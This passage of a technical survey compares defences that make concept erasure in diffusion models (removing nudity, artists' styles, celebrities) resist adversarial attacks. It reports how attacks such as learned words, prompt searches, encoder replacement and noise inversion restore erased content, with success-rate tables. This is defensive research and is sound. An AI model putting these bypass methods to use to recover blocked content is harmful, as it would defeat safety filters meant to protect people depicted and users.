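The prompts $\tilde c$ come from a set of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", from which a language model has removed any that might lead to the target concept. Adding this term restored image quality, but also most of the attack's success. The values in both columns were low only when the text encoder was trained instead of the U-Net.

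It is harder to tell how much of that result is due to adversarial training. Plain ESD on the text encoder resisted the attack even better, but it ruined the images. The missing control is a text encoder trained with the retention term but without adversarial prompts. If that encoder also reached about 21%, the inner search would have contributed nothing.

The text-encoder version did even better on other concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style, compared with 36% against ESD, and 6% of the time for churches, compared with 60%. FID was 16.96 for Van Gogh's style and 18.06 for churches. The CLIP scores, 0.308 and 0.305, were close to the original model's 0.311, but for nudity the score fell to 0.290. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, whereas nudity required many more layers.

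The attack steps make training slow. Each of the 1,000 updates includes 30 of them and takes 78.57 seconds on an RTX A6000 graphics card, for a total of about 22 hours. A faster version uses one attack step per update and takes about 3.4 hours, but the attack success rate for nudity rises from 21.13% to 28.87%.

Like TEA, AdvUnlearn is also easy to undo once its weights are downloadable, because users can put the public encoder back.

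### Collecting the attacks first

AdvUnlearn uses each adversarial prompt for one update and then discards it, so a later update might restore a vulnerability that an earlier one had removed. STEREO, published in 2025, separates the search for adversarial prompts from the final erasure.

1. It erases the concept, then uses Textual Inversion to learn a new word that makes the partly erased model draw it again.
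2. It erases that word too and learns another. Because the earlier words no longer work, each search has to find a new route.
3. After several rounds, it erases the concept's name and all the collected words together, with harmless anchor prompts as the reference for what the model should still produce.

The search for a word is much like Concept Inversion, which may be why STEREO resisted learned words so well in the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. The damage to its other images may also have contributed.

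### A different target for the erased prompt

The methods so far change which inputs the developer erases. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also change what the model should predict for those inputs. They argue that one word doesn't represent a whole concept well. After ESD erased "nudity", the noise predictions for that word and its closest synonym moved far from the originals, but those for three looser synonyms hardly moved.

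ESD pushes the model away from the original prediction for the target prompt $c$. AEGIS replaces $c$ with a learned embedding $c'$, the adversarial erasure target, which minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

So the original model's prediction for $c'$ should lie close to both models' predictions for the target prompt. For instance, suppose the original model predicts 0.8 for Van Gogh and 0.2 without a prompt, and the partly erased model predicts 0.4 for Van Gogh. The best $c'$ is one for which the original model predicts 0.6, halfway between the two. The new training target is 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.2, instead of ESD's −0.4. With a single number, this merely weakens the push. With a whole latent, it also changes the direction of the push, and Li and colleagues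 believe the new direction points away from the centre of the concept. (An appendix describes $c'$ as deliberately far from that centre, but the update rule moves it closer.)

Like AdvUnlearn, AEGIS also runs an inner search with P4D's loss. It then trains the U-Net to give the new target prediction for the adversarial prompt. Both searches take one step per update.

For retention, AEGIS uses no prompts or images. It penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$. The gradient of this penalty, $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$, often conflicts with the gradient of the erasing loss, $g_e$. If the two point in broadly the same direction, AEGIS uses $g_e$ alone. If they conflict, meaning that $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle$ is negative, it uses

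$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose the model has two weights and the first is now 1 above its original value, so $g_r = (1, 0)$. An erasing gradient of (−3, 4) would push the first weight up further. With $\omega = 1$, the formula gives (0, 4), which changes only the second weight. With $\omega = 0.5$, it gives (−1.5, 4), which keeps half of the conflicting change. AEGIS starts with $\omega = 0$ to prioritize erasure, then adjusts $\omega$ during training.

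The paper offers a theorem that this projection helps retention, but the theorem requires the penalty's curvature to be at least 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 200,000 in the experiments. The penalty has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the theorem doesn't apply and the case for the projection depends on the experiments.

A smaller test suggests that the new target lowers the attack's success rate more than the inner search for adversarial prompts does. With ESD's original target, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 76.05% of cases. Adding only AdvUnlearn's adversarial prompts reduced this to 64.79%, using only the new target reduced it to 26.06%, and combining the two reduced it to 5.63%.

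### The methods under the same attacks

Li and colleagues ran P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk (UDA below) and Ring-A-Bell against many erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Success rates are percentages, and FID comes from 10,000 COCO captions. SalUn trains only the weights that matter most for the target concept.

| Method | Nudity: P4D | Nudity: UDA | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | FID | Van Gogh: P4D | Van Gogh: UDA | Van Gogh: Ring-A-Bell | FID |
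|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.62 | 79.58 | 33.10 | 17.10 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 16.31 |
| RECE | 87.32 | 72.54 | 13.38 | 17.61 | – | – | 40 | 17.59 |
| ESD | 87.94 | 73.24 | 69.72 | 18.18 | 62 | 36 | 42 | 18.71 |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net | 80.14 | 64.79 | 59.86 | 19.34 | 58 | 38 | 30 | 19.42 |
| STEREO | 45.77 | 14.08 | 7.04 | 18.27 | 48 | 30 | 24 | 20.42 |
| SalUn | 19.86 | 11.27 | 7.04 | 33.62 | – | – | – | – |
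| AEGIS | 12.06 | 8.45 | 3.52 | 17.43 | 36 | 12 | 10 | 17.25 |

RECE improved modestly on UCE under the two white-box attacks and much more under Ring-A-Bell, but its CLIP score for nudity fell from 0.309 to 0.294. STEREO had much lower success rates than ESD under all three attacks for nudity, but its CLIP score was also lower, at 0.286 compared with 0.302. AEGIS had the lowest success rate in every column, with CLIP scores of 0.303 for nudity and 0.310 for Van Gogh. It took 2.01 hours to train on an RTX A6000, twice as long as ESD. On the same kind of card, the team measured 31.23 hours for AdvUnlearn, longer than AdvUnlearn's own timing implies.

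According to the paper's introduction, AEGIS reduces attack success by about 5.31% for nudity and 24% for Van Gogh, but the introduction doesn't name the baseline. These figures match percentage-point differences averaged over P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The baseline must be SalUn for nudity, where the differences are 7.80 and 2.82 points, and AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh, where they are 22 and 26 points. STEREO was a stronger baseline than AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh, and AEGIS improves on it by an average of 15 points.

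The comparison also uses a weaker form of AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues trained it on the U-Net so that every method changed the same component, whereas the recommended version trains the text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds less often against AEGIS than against the U-Net version for nudity (8.45% versus 21.13%), more often for Van Gogh (12% versus 2%) and equally often for churches (6%). Replacing the text encoder with the public one undoes the recommended version of AdvUnlearn but not AEGIS.

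Some of the comparison figures look like copying errors. For Van Gogh, RECE's rates under P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are identical to Forget-Me-Not's, and two other methods' results also match those of older methods. The table above therefore omits RECE's rates. The FID of 19.34 for AdvUnlearn is what Zhang and colleagues reported for the text encoder; their U-Net version had 19.88. These apparent errors don't affect AEGIS's own success rates, but they make independent replication more important.

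AEGIS was also less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. There, UnlearnDiffAtk restored nudity in 26.76% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 28%. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model mixes concepts more, which makes them harder to remove separately.

### Other ways to run the inner search

Receler, from 2023, was an early method of this kind. It keeps the original weights fixed, attaches small trainable modules to the U-Net, and trains them against learned prompt vectors. RACE instead starts from the target prompt's embedding and adds a perturbation $\delta$, with each component limited to a fixed size. It searches for the $\delta$ that best helps the model predict the noise in a picture of the concept, much as UnlearnDiffAtk does with tokens.

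Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, object that such searches may wander away from the concept. Their method, S-GRACE, has a language model write a set of prompts related to the concept and starts each search from a random few of them, joined together. It also adds a second term to the attack loss:

$$\min_{c'} \; \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\theta(c') - T(p)\rVert^2$$

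Here $T$ is the original text encoder, $T_\theta$ the current one, and $p$ the target prompt. The first term finds inputs that still produce the picture. The second keeps the embeddings of those inputs close to the concept's original embedding. The outer update changes only the text encoder and compares embeddings rather than noise predictions. S-GRACE uses 32 adversarial examples, compared with AdvUnlearn's 1,000, and Yin and colleagues report that it takes 90% less training time than earlier methods.

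To support the objection, they measured the average distance between each method's adversarial examples and 200 ordinary prompts about nudity. The distance was 188 for RACE and Receler, 108 for AdvUnlearn and 23 for S-GRACE, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell in the same order. That fits their explanation, but they compared only a few methods, which also differ in many other ways. For example, AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both train the text encoder, which Zhang and colleagues had already found more effective.

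The table compares the methods on erasing nudity, again in per cent. FID here is based on 30,000 captions, and the original model scores 14.05. Some figures come from the team's own reproductions, and others appear to come from earlier papers.

| Method | Plain prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.00 | 75.00 | 26.06 | 80.00 | 30.12 | 14.36 |
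| RECE | 15.49 | 64.79 | 13.38 | 65.49 | 30.95 | 14.45 |
| RACE | 5.00 | 49.00 | 19.72 | 47.00 | 29.42 | 16.05 |
| Receler | 26.76 | 31.20 | 1.10 | 42.25 | 31.02 | 14.10 |
| STEREO | 3.52 | 29.58 | 7.75 | 30.99 | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 19.72 | 16.90 | 21.13 | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | 2.11 | 14.79 | 5.63 | 12.68 | 29.44 | 15.01 |

S-GRACE did best under both white-box attacks, but it was much less effective for broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered violence in 37.62% of cases and illegal activity in 73.47%.

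These results often disagree with the AEGIS team's. P4D's success rate against Receler is 31.20% here but 65.49% in the AEGIS team's results. Against STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds more often here (30.99% versus 14.08%), but P4D succeeds less often (29.58% versus 45.77%). Nominally the same attack on the same erasure method can therefore give success rates more than 30 points apart, a far larger gap than the improvements usually reported for new methods over older ones.

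### What robustness costs

The two-number example also shows why robustness tends to damage other content. The same matrix handles both the target phrase and the preserved word, so each embedding added to the erase list makes the word's old output harder to keep. Developers can protect the word more strongly and leave the model more open to attack, or block the attack more strongly and change the word's output more.

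Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\gamma$ of AdvUnlearn's retention term to measure this trade-off for nudity. At a weight of 0.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 13.18% of cases and the CLIP score was 0.282. At 0.7, these figures rose to 36.63% and 0.300. The attack's success rate against AdvUnlearn therefore depends on the chosen weight, and the paper's 21.13% comes from a weight of 0.3.

Some methods resist attacks almost entirely because they damage the model's ability to generate images. EraseDiff reduced the attack's success rate for nudity to 2.11%, the lowest in the AdvUnlearn comparison, but its FID was 233.31 and it generated similar images whatever the prompt. An attack success rate is therefore uninformative without a retention score.

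AEGIS seems to soften the trade-off, since its attack success rates and FID for nudity are both lower than those of ESD, AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, and STEREO. The gradient projection helped lower both. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 8.45% to 26.24% and FID from 17.43 to 19.84. Replacing the weight penalty with a retention set from COCO raised the success rate only to 9.93% and FID to 18.15. This is weak evidence for avoiding retention data, because such a small difference in FID means little.

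Staying close to the original weights also doesn't guarantee that any particular concept survives, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on one concept and almost none on the rest.

### Harmless concepts that disappear with the target

In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues studied this damage to harmless concepts that often appear in the same pictures as the target, such as stars in Van Gogh's paintings, fresh water around a tench, and people in nude images. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, STEREO or AGE (another method that chooses its substitute concepts automatically), the models often failed to draw these things even when the prompt didn't mention the target. For example, a model with nudity erased might not draw a person when asked for "a person".

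To measure this at scale, the team generates images from prompts for one such concept, for example stars, and uses CLIP to compare each image with the concept's name and the names of 80 everyday objects. The CARE score is the percentage of images that match the concept's name best.

People also checked whether the concept was visible in the images, and their counts correlated closely with the score (0.905). The main exception was STEREO's images of people, which scored lower than the human counts because the figures were present but barely recognisable. The test covers only one harmless concept for each of three targets, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how the methods rank overall.

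AdvUnlearn's tests suggest why retention sets fail to prevent this. When a language model removed prompts that might lead to nudity from the COCO retention set, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 38.03% to 21.13%. The filter removes the harmless prompts closest to the target, whose concepts most need protection. Everyday captions often mention people, so the loss of people may also partly explain why AdvUnlearn's CLIP score fell more for nudity than for the other concepts.

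Kim and colleagues propose ReCARE, which builds a retention set from the target's own pictures. CLIP first picks the words that best fit many of these pictures. The method then discards the words that lie too close to the target or have nothing to do with it. It measures closeness by removing the part of a word's embedding that points towards the target $e_c$ and taking the length of what remains:

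$$r(e) = \lVert e - (e \cdot e_c)\, e_c \rVert$$

For instance, suppose the embedding of Van Gogh is (0, 1). Subtracting each word's component in that direction leaves a remainder of length 0.2 for "Vincent" at (0.2, 0.98), 0.7 for "stars" at (0.7, 0.71), and 0.99 for an unrelated word at (0.99, 0.1). ReCARE groups the words into clusters and drops the clusters with the lowest and highest average remainders, so "stars" would survive this step. A second filter removes remaining words that still resemble the target.

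Training then keeps the noise predictions for the surviving words close to the originals. To erase the concept, ReCARE uses STEREO's search for words that restore it, and subtracts the concept from the predictions for harmless words. In the human check, ReCARE preserved people, stars and fresh water much better than the older methods. Kim and colleagues did not test AEGIS, so it is unknown whether keeping the weights close to the originals, as AEGIS does, also protects these concepts.

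### Attacks absent from training

Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because AdvUnlearn trains against P4D's loss. UnlearnDiffAtk's loss is nearly the same, so it is a weak test of resistance to unseen attacks. For nudity, P4D succeeded in 19.72% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 21.13%, a difference of two prompts.

Concept Inversion is a harder test. The table gives success rates in per cent, all against AdvUnlearn's text encoder except those in the second column.

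| Target | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | UnlearnDiffAtk | PEZ | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24 | 21.13 | 3.52 | 39.44 |
| Van Gogh | 36 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Church | 60 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Parachute | 58 | 14 | 0 | 48 |
| Tench | 48 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | 26 | 8 | 4 | 44 |

Learned words recovered every concept much more often than searched prompts did, and for garbage trucks they did better than UnlearnDiffAtk had against ESD. AdvUnlearn's inner search also learns free vectors, so the model had already been trained against this type of input. But that search always places its vector before the target's name and restarts at every update, while Concept Inversion fits a word to several pictures of the concept. Some of these successes may again reflect new learning rather than incomplete erasure.

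Even this test doesn't remove the defense, because the learned word still passes through the edited encoder. Someone with the weights could bypass that encoder. Text-free inversion, as in TINA+, should also work about as well on the edited model as on the original, apart from any difference caused by a change in the empty prompt's embedding.

The edited encoder also gives some protection to other image models. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then put it into three related models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. The rate fell less in two models that users had customised, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. The encoder appears to protect best when the image model closely resembles the one used in training.

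The AEGIS paper tests three attacks, all of which search for prompts. P4D uses the same loss as AEGIS's inner search, but it still recovered Van Gogh's style in 36% of cases, compared with only 12% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Training against a loss therefore doesn't ensure that the model will resist a longer search using that loss. The paper reports no results for attacks that use learned words or chosen starting noise.

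Receler and STEREO showed similar limits in the tests described earlier. Receler trains against learned vectors, but both BEAP's readable prompts and words learned on the erased model got past it. STEREO withstood learned words, the kind of attack it trains on, but was more vulnerable when the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it. The next section covers an October 2026 comparison that tests defenses under seven attacks.

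## Defences that do not train against attacks

Adversarial training protects a model best against inputs similar to those found by the search used in training. Some developers skip this search and start from a theory of why erased concepts come back. Three of the methods below change the model's weights based on such a theory: one removes connections, one chooses training noise more carefully, and one trains on edited images. The others leave the weights unchanged and add safeguards around the sampler.

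### Cutting connections instead of adjusting them

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, examined what happens inside an erased model during an attack. They ran the original model and an ESD model on prompts that name the target concept. In each layer, they picked out the five channels whose activity ESD had reduced most and called them concept neurons. ESD had reduced these neurons' activity for the training prompt but left them connected. When UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts restored the concept, the concept neurons changed more than the others, and the paper's examples show them becoming active again.

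Pruning sets individual weights to zero, so that a connection carries nothing whatever the prompt. The method keeps the original weights $\theta^*$ fixed and learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones:

$$\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^* \odot M}(x_t, c, t) - y\rVert^2$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and $y$ is the training target of an existing method, either ESD or concept ablation. Gradient descent can't move an entry directly from 1 to 0, so during training each entry is $1/(1+e^{-10m})$, where $m$ can be any number and starts at 1, giving the entry an initial value of 0.99995. At the end, entries above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. With the ESD target, this removes only about one weight in 100,000.

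In the earlier two-number example, pruning the first weight changes the matrix from (0.8, 0.3) to (0, 0.3). The target phrase at (1, 0) now gives 0 instead of 0.8, the preserved word at (0, 1) still gives 0.3, and changing an embedding's first number no longer affects the output. However, the embedding (0, 2.67) still gives 0.8. Pruning permanently blocks attacks that rely on the removed weight, but an attacker may find an embedding that produces the same output through the remaining weights.

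The paper reports how often erasure held, and the table converts those figures into attack success rates, in per cent. The object rows are averages over tench, parachute, church and garbage truck, with 50 prompts each.

| Target | Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 20 | 60 | 61 |
| Nudity | Pruning with ESD's target | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Nudity | Concept ablation | 37 | 83 | 74 |
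| Nudity | Pruning with ablation's target | 17 | 64 | 58 |
| Objects | ESD | 5.5 | 27.5 | 21.5 |
| Objects | Pruning with ESD's target | 4 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Objects | UCE | 2.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

Pruning helped a great deal for nudity but much less for objects, where ordinary UCE did at least as well. For parachutes, the P4D attack succeeded more often after pruning (26%) than after ESD (18%). *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* claims an improvement of nearly 40% for nudity in its preprint abstract, but about 30% in the abstract of its conference version.

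It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from finding the right weights. Removing the smallest 10% of all weights, before or after ESD, made the model more robust too, though less so than the learned mask. Switching off the concept neurons worsened FID from 14.32 to 17.31, probably because they also help generate other concepts, while the learned mask gave an FID of 13.60. Both attacks in these tests search for prompts, so the results don't show whether pruning would stop an attack that uses a learned word.

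### Training on the seeds that still show the concept

Methods such as ESD generate their training images from random starting noise. After some training, most starting noises no longer produce the target concept, and further training on them achieves little. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), the team behind BEAP, propose concentrating on the noises that still produce the concept. Their method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, can be added to any erasure method that trains in steps.

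1. The current model generates images from 20 random starting noises.
2. A classifier gives each image a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for the target concept.
3. Each noise receives the weight $w_i = a_i/(\bar a + \gamma)$, where $\bar a$ is the average score and $\gamma$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The erasure method updates the model on the four images with the largest weights, and multiplies each one's loss by its weight.

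Suppose there are four noises, with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Dividing each score by the average, 0.25, gives weights of 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Ordinary training would give each noise 25% of the total weight, but here the first gets 90%.

The formula for the weights comes from importance sampling. The team would like to draw noises from a distribution that favours those that produce the concept:

$$U(x_T \mid c) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_T;\,0, I)\,A(x_T, c)}{Z(c)}$$

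where $A$ is the classifier's score for the resulting image and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can sample from $U$ directly. But averaging over ordinary noise gives the same result if each sample's loss is multiplied by the ratio of the two densities, which is $A/Z$. The batch average $\bar a$ serves as an estimate of $Z$.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested how much the starting noise matters by running 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD, first with the benchmark's fixed seed and then with 20 others. For the prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed seed, they measured the share of new images that did show it, which they call re-emergence. Without any attack, re-emergence was 55% for Forget-Me-Not, 25% for UCE and 22% for MACE.

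The table gives results, in per cent, for four methods before and after adding Adaptive Noise Sampling. ACE trains the model's predictions both with and without a prompt, and EAP adds a term that protects other concepts. NudeNet guided the training, and OpenNSFW2 evaluated the images for the first two columns of results.

| Method | Nudity over 20 seeds | Re-emergence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
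|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8 → 5.0 | 7 → 2 | 45.7 → 35.6 | 76.4 → 23.3 |
| ACE | 12.3 → 1.5 | 4 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| EAP | 28.6 → 16.0 | 25 → 10 | 53.1 → 32.4 | 21.7 → 15.6 |
| Receler | 17.3 → 8.2 | 12 → 6 | 1.4 → 0.4 | 19.1 → 11.9 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues say that fixed-seed tests create an illusion of safety. Testing with a single seed can miss prompts that pass once but fail when the user tries again. The average failure rate barely changes, though. ESD failed on 14.0% of prompts with the fixed seed and on 12.8% of images across 20 seeds.

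The method was developed for random noise, but it also lowered the success rate of both prompt attacks in every row. The largest drop was for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell still succeeded against the improved ESD model in more than a third of cases, so training on difficult seeds does not remove the need to cover more prompts.

Five people also labelled 2,000 images per method. In their labels, the nudity rate fell from 24.0% to 2.8% for ESD and from 24.6% to 1.2% for ACE, both better than the detector's results. For Receler, it fell only from 33.0% to 21.8%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the number of failures with ESD dropped by 63%. The reductions were smaller (25 to 30%) on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which required other erasure methods. Generating 20 images for every update slows training. The full run for ESD took seven and a half hours on an A100 instead of four and a half.

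The results for artistic styles are much less trustworthy. Adding the method to ESD raises accuracy on the remaining styles by exactly 2.51 percentage points for nine of the ten erased styles, and accuracy on other content by exactly 2.75 points, also for nine of the ten. The gains with EAP and Receler are similarly uniform. Gains from separately trained and tested models would not match to a hundredth of a point, so these figures need an explanation or a rerun before anyone relies on them.

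The team acknowledges that very rare noise samples may never come up in training or testing. This matters little for ordinary users, who draw their noise at random, but someone who inverts a picture directly finds the noise that produces it, even if it is rare.

### VisualErase and its training target

ESD, even with pruning or better seeds, defines erasure through the prompt, whereas VisualErase, published in October 2026, defines it through pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the target concept, and the other is an edited copy without it. The model is trained to produce the edited copy when it denoises the first picture.

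Xiang and colleagues made the copies with image-editing tools based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Van Gogh's style, they made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures, using edge and depth maps to preserve the layout. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50 pictures with that of an invented person. For nudity, they added clothes in 109 pictures. In the last two cases, every pixel outside the edited area stayed the same.

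The training target follows from the equation that adds noise to a picture. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the picture with the concept and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the latent of its edited copy. At step $t$, the noisy latent is

$$z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are known numbers that set the proportions of picture and noise. If the model predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$, rearranging the equation gives its estimate of the clean picture, $(z_t - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. VisualErase requires this estimate to equal the edited copy. Solving for the prediction gives the target:

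$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\bigl(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Substituting the first equation gives the second form, which shows that the model must learn to predict the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, as if the concept were noise to be removed. Where the pictures are identical, the target is just the real noise. The factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ is largest when little noise has been added, so the corrections are largest for nearly finished pictures.

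For example, let the latent be 1 for the Van Gogh picture and 0.4 for the realistic copy, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The noisy latent is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The target noise is (1.1 − 0.32)/0.6 = 1.3, while the true noise is 0.5. A model that predicts 1.3 estimates the clean latent as (1.1 − 0.78)/0.8 = 0.4, which is the latent of the realistic copy.

The model learns this target twice for each noisy picture, once with the picture's own prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the two losses have equal weight. Learning it both ways also keeps classifier-free guidance from pushing the prediction past the target. In the example, if the model learned the target of 1.3 only with the picture's prompt, its prediction with an empty prompt would stay at 0.5. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction would then be 0.5 + 7.5 × (1.3 − 0.5) = 6.5. If both predictions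 are 1.3, the guided prediction is 1.3 too.

Every image the model generates depends on the empty-prompt prediction, so changing it could damage unrelated content. To prevent this, a third loss keeps the model's predictions for noised versions of the edited copies close to the original model's. Training the model to erase Van Gogh's style takes 1,000 updates to the attention layers and 14.2 minutes on an H100 graphics card, compared with 30.0 minutes for STEREO in the same test. Neither time includes preparing the pictures.

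### Seven attacks on Van Gogh's style

Xiang and colleagues tested the result with six attacks that use prompts or learned words, and with TINA+, which uses starting noise instead of text. The table gives success rates in per cent for Van Gogh's style. An attack counted as a success only when the classifier ranked Van Gogh first. UDA is UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model | Plain prompts | PEZ | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UDA | Concept Inversion | TINA+ | FID | CLIP score |
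|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 60 | 76 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| RECE | 18 | 0 | 14 | 20 | 62 | 64 | 40 | 72 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

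The row for the original model shows the practical ceiling for each attack. TINA+ found the style in 76% of cases where nothing had been erased, so AdvUnlearn's 68% is about nine tenths of what the attack can achieve. Against TINA+, its adversarial training was almost worthless. STEREO's 46% is about three fifths of the ceiling. Concept Inversion has a lower ceiling of 60%, and AdvUnlearn's 44% is nearly three quarters of it. (AdvUnlearn's own team measured 28% for that attack.)

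VisualErase's advantage over STEREO comes almost entirely from its results against the TINA+ attack. On the other six attacks, the two differ only on Concept Inversion, by two cases in 50 (4%). VisualErase also damaged ordinary images less, but only by one FID point, which is small.

### Where the protection comes from

Xiang and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts of the loss removed, again for Van Gogh's style.

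| Losses used | TINA+ success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus retention | 0% | 14.7 |

The loss with the empty prompt provides nearly all the protection against TINA+. Without it, using edited pictures as the target protects no better than using ESD's target, and TINA+ succeeded against ESD in 60% of cases. The loss with the prompt adds two percentage points of protection. It may matter more against attacks that use text, but this comparison includes only TINA+.

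VisualErase trains with an empty prompt, which TINA+ also uses. It doesn't train on attack outputs, and what it learns from its training pictures still has to generalize to new noise. Even so, its score of zero under TINA+ is weaker evidence than success against an unrelated attack would be, as with STEREO's results against learned words.

The results also depended on which layers the team trained. When they trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which process the text, TINA+ still succeeded in 46% of cases. Training only the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, reduced TINA+'s success rate to zero, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 6% of cases. Training both kinds of attention stopped both attacks. This supports the view that erasing a concept requires changing how the model processes both images and prompts.

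ACE already trained the prediction a model makes without a prompt, to keep erased concepts from returning when users edit images. In the seeds paper, it performed well under UnlearnDiffAtk even before Adaptive Noise Sampling. VisualErase's comparison does not include ACE, so it is unclear how much the paired pictures help. Attacking an ACE-trained model with TINA+ would show whether an empty-prompt loss is enough without them.

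### Celebrities and nudity

The results for the other two targets look similar. The table's third column gives the highest success rate, in per cent, among the six attacks that use prompts or learned words. The nudity figures come from the team's strict new judge.

| Target | Model | Best of six attacks | TINA+ | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | Original | 100 | 100 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
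| Taylor Swift | ESD | 98 | 96 | 13.0 | 26.5 |
| Taylor Swift | STEREO | 0 | 94 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Taylor Swift | VisualErase | 8 | 6 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Nudity | Original | 70.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Nudity | ESD | 46.5 | 39.0 | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 49.3 | 44.9 | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| Nudity | SalUn | 0 | 47.5 | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 1.1 | 47.5 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Nudity | VisualErase | 0.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 26.6 |

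For nudity, TINA+'s success rates against AdvUnlearn, SalUn and STEREO are slightly above its 42.4% on the original model. The differences amount to a few cases, so the erasure did not make the attack stronger, and these defenses most likely had no measurable effect on it.

When the erased concept was Taylor Swift, STEREO blocked all six text-based attacks, but TINA+ recovered her face in 94% of cases. VisualErase reduced that to 6%, or three hits. The team dismissed eight other hits as false alarms, but those came from prompt attacks, so that explanation doesn't cover the three under TINA+.

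VisualErase resists inversion better than older defenses whichever detector is used, but its lead against prompt attacks on nudity depends on the detector. By NudeNet's count, the inversion attack TINA+ succeeded against VisualErase in 19.5% of cases and against SalUn, the next best method, in 73.7%. Some of VisualErase's successes under the strict judge are images in which the model itself generated a blur where the exposed body would have been.

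Erasing nudity also required a different training setup. The team compared six setups by TINA+ success rate and image quality. Training only the attention layers left a success rate of 6.8%. The chosen setup ranked the weights outside the cross-attention layers by how strongly the erasing loss would change them, and trained only the top 10%. Because TINA+ was used both to choose the setup and to test it, the final 0% success rate is probably a little optimistic.

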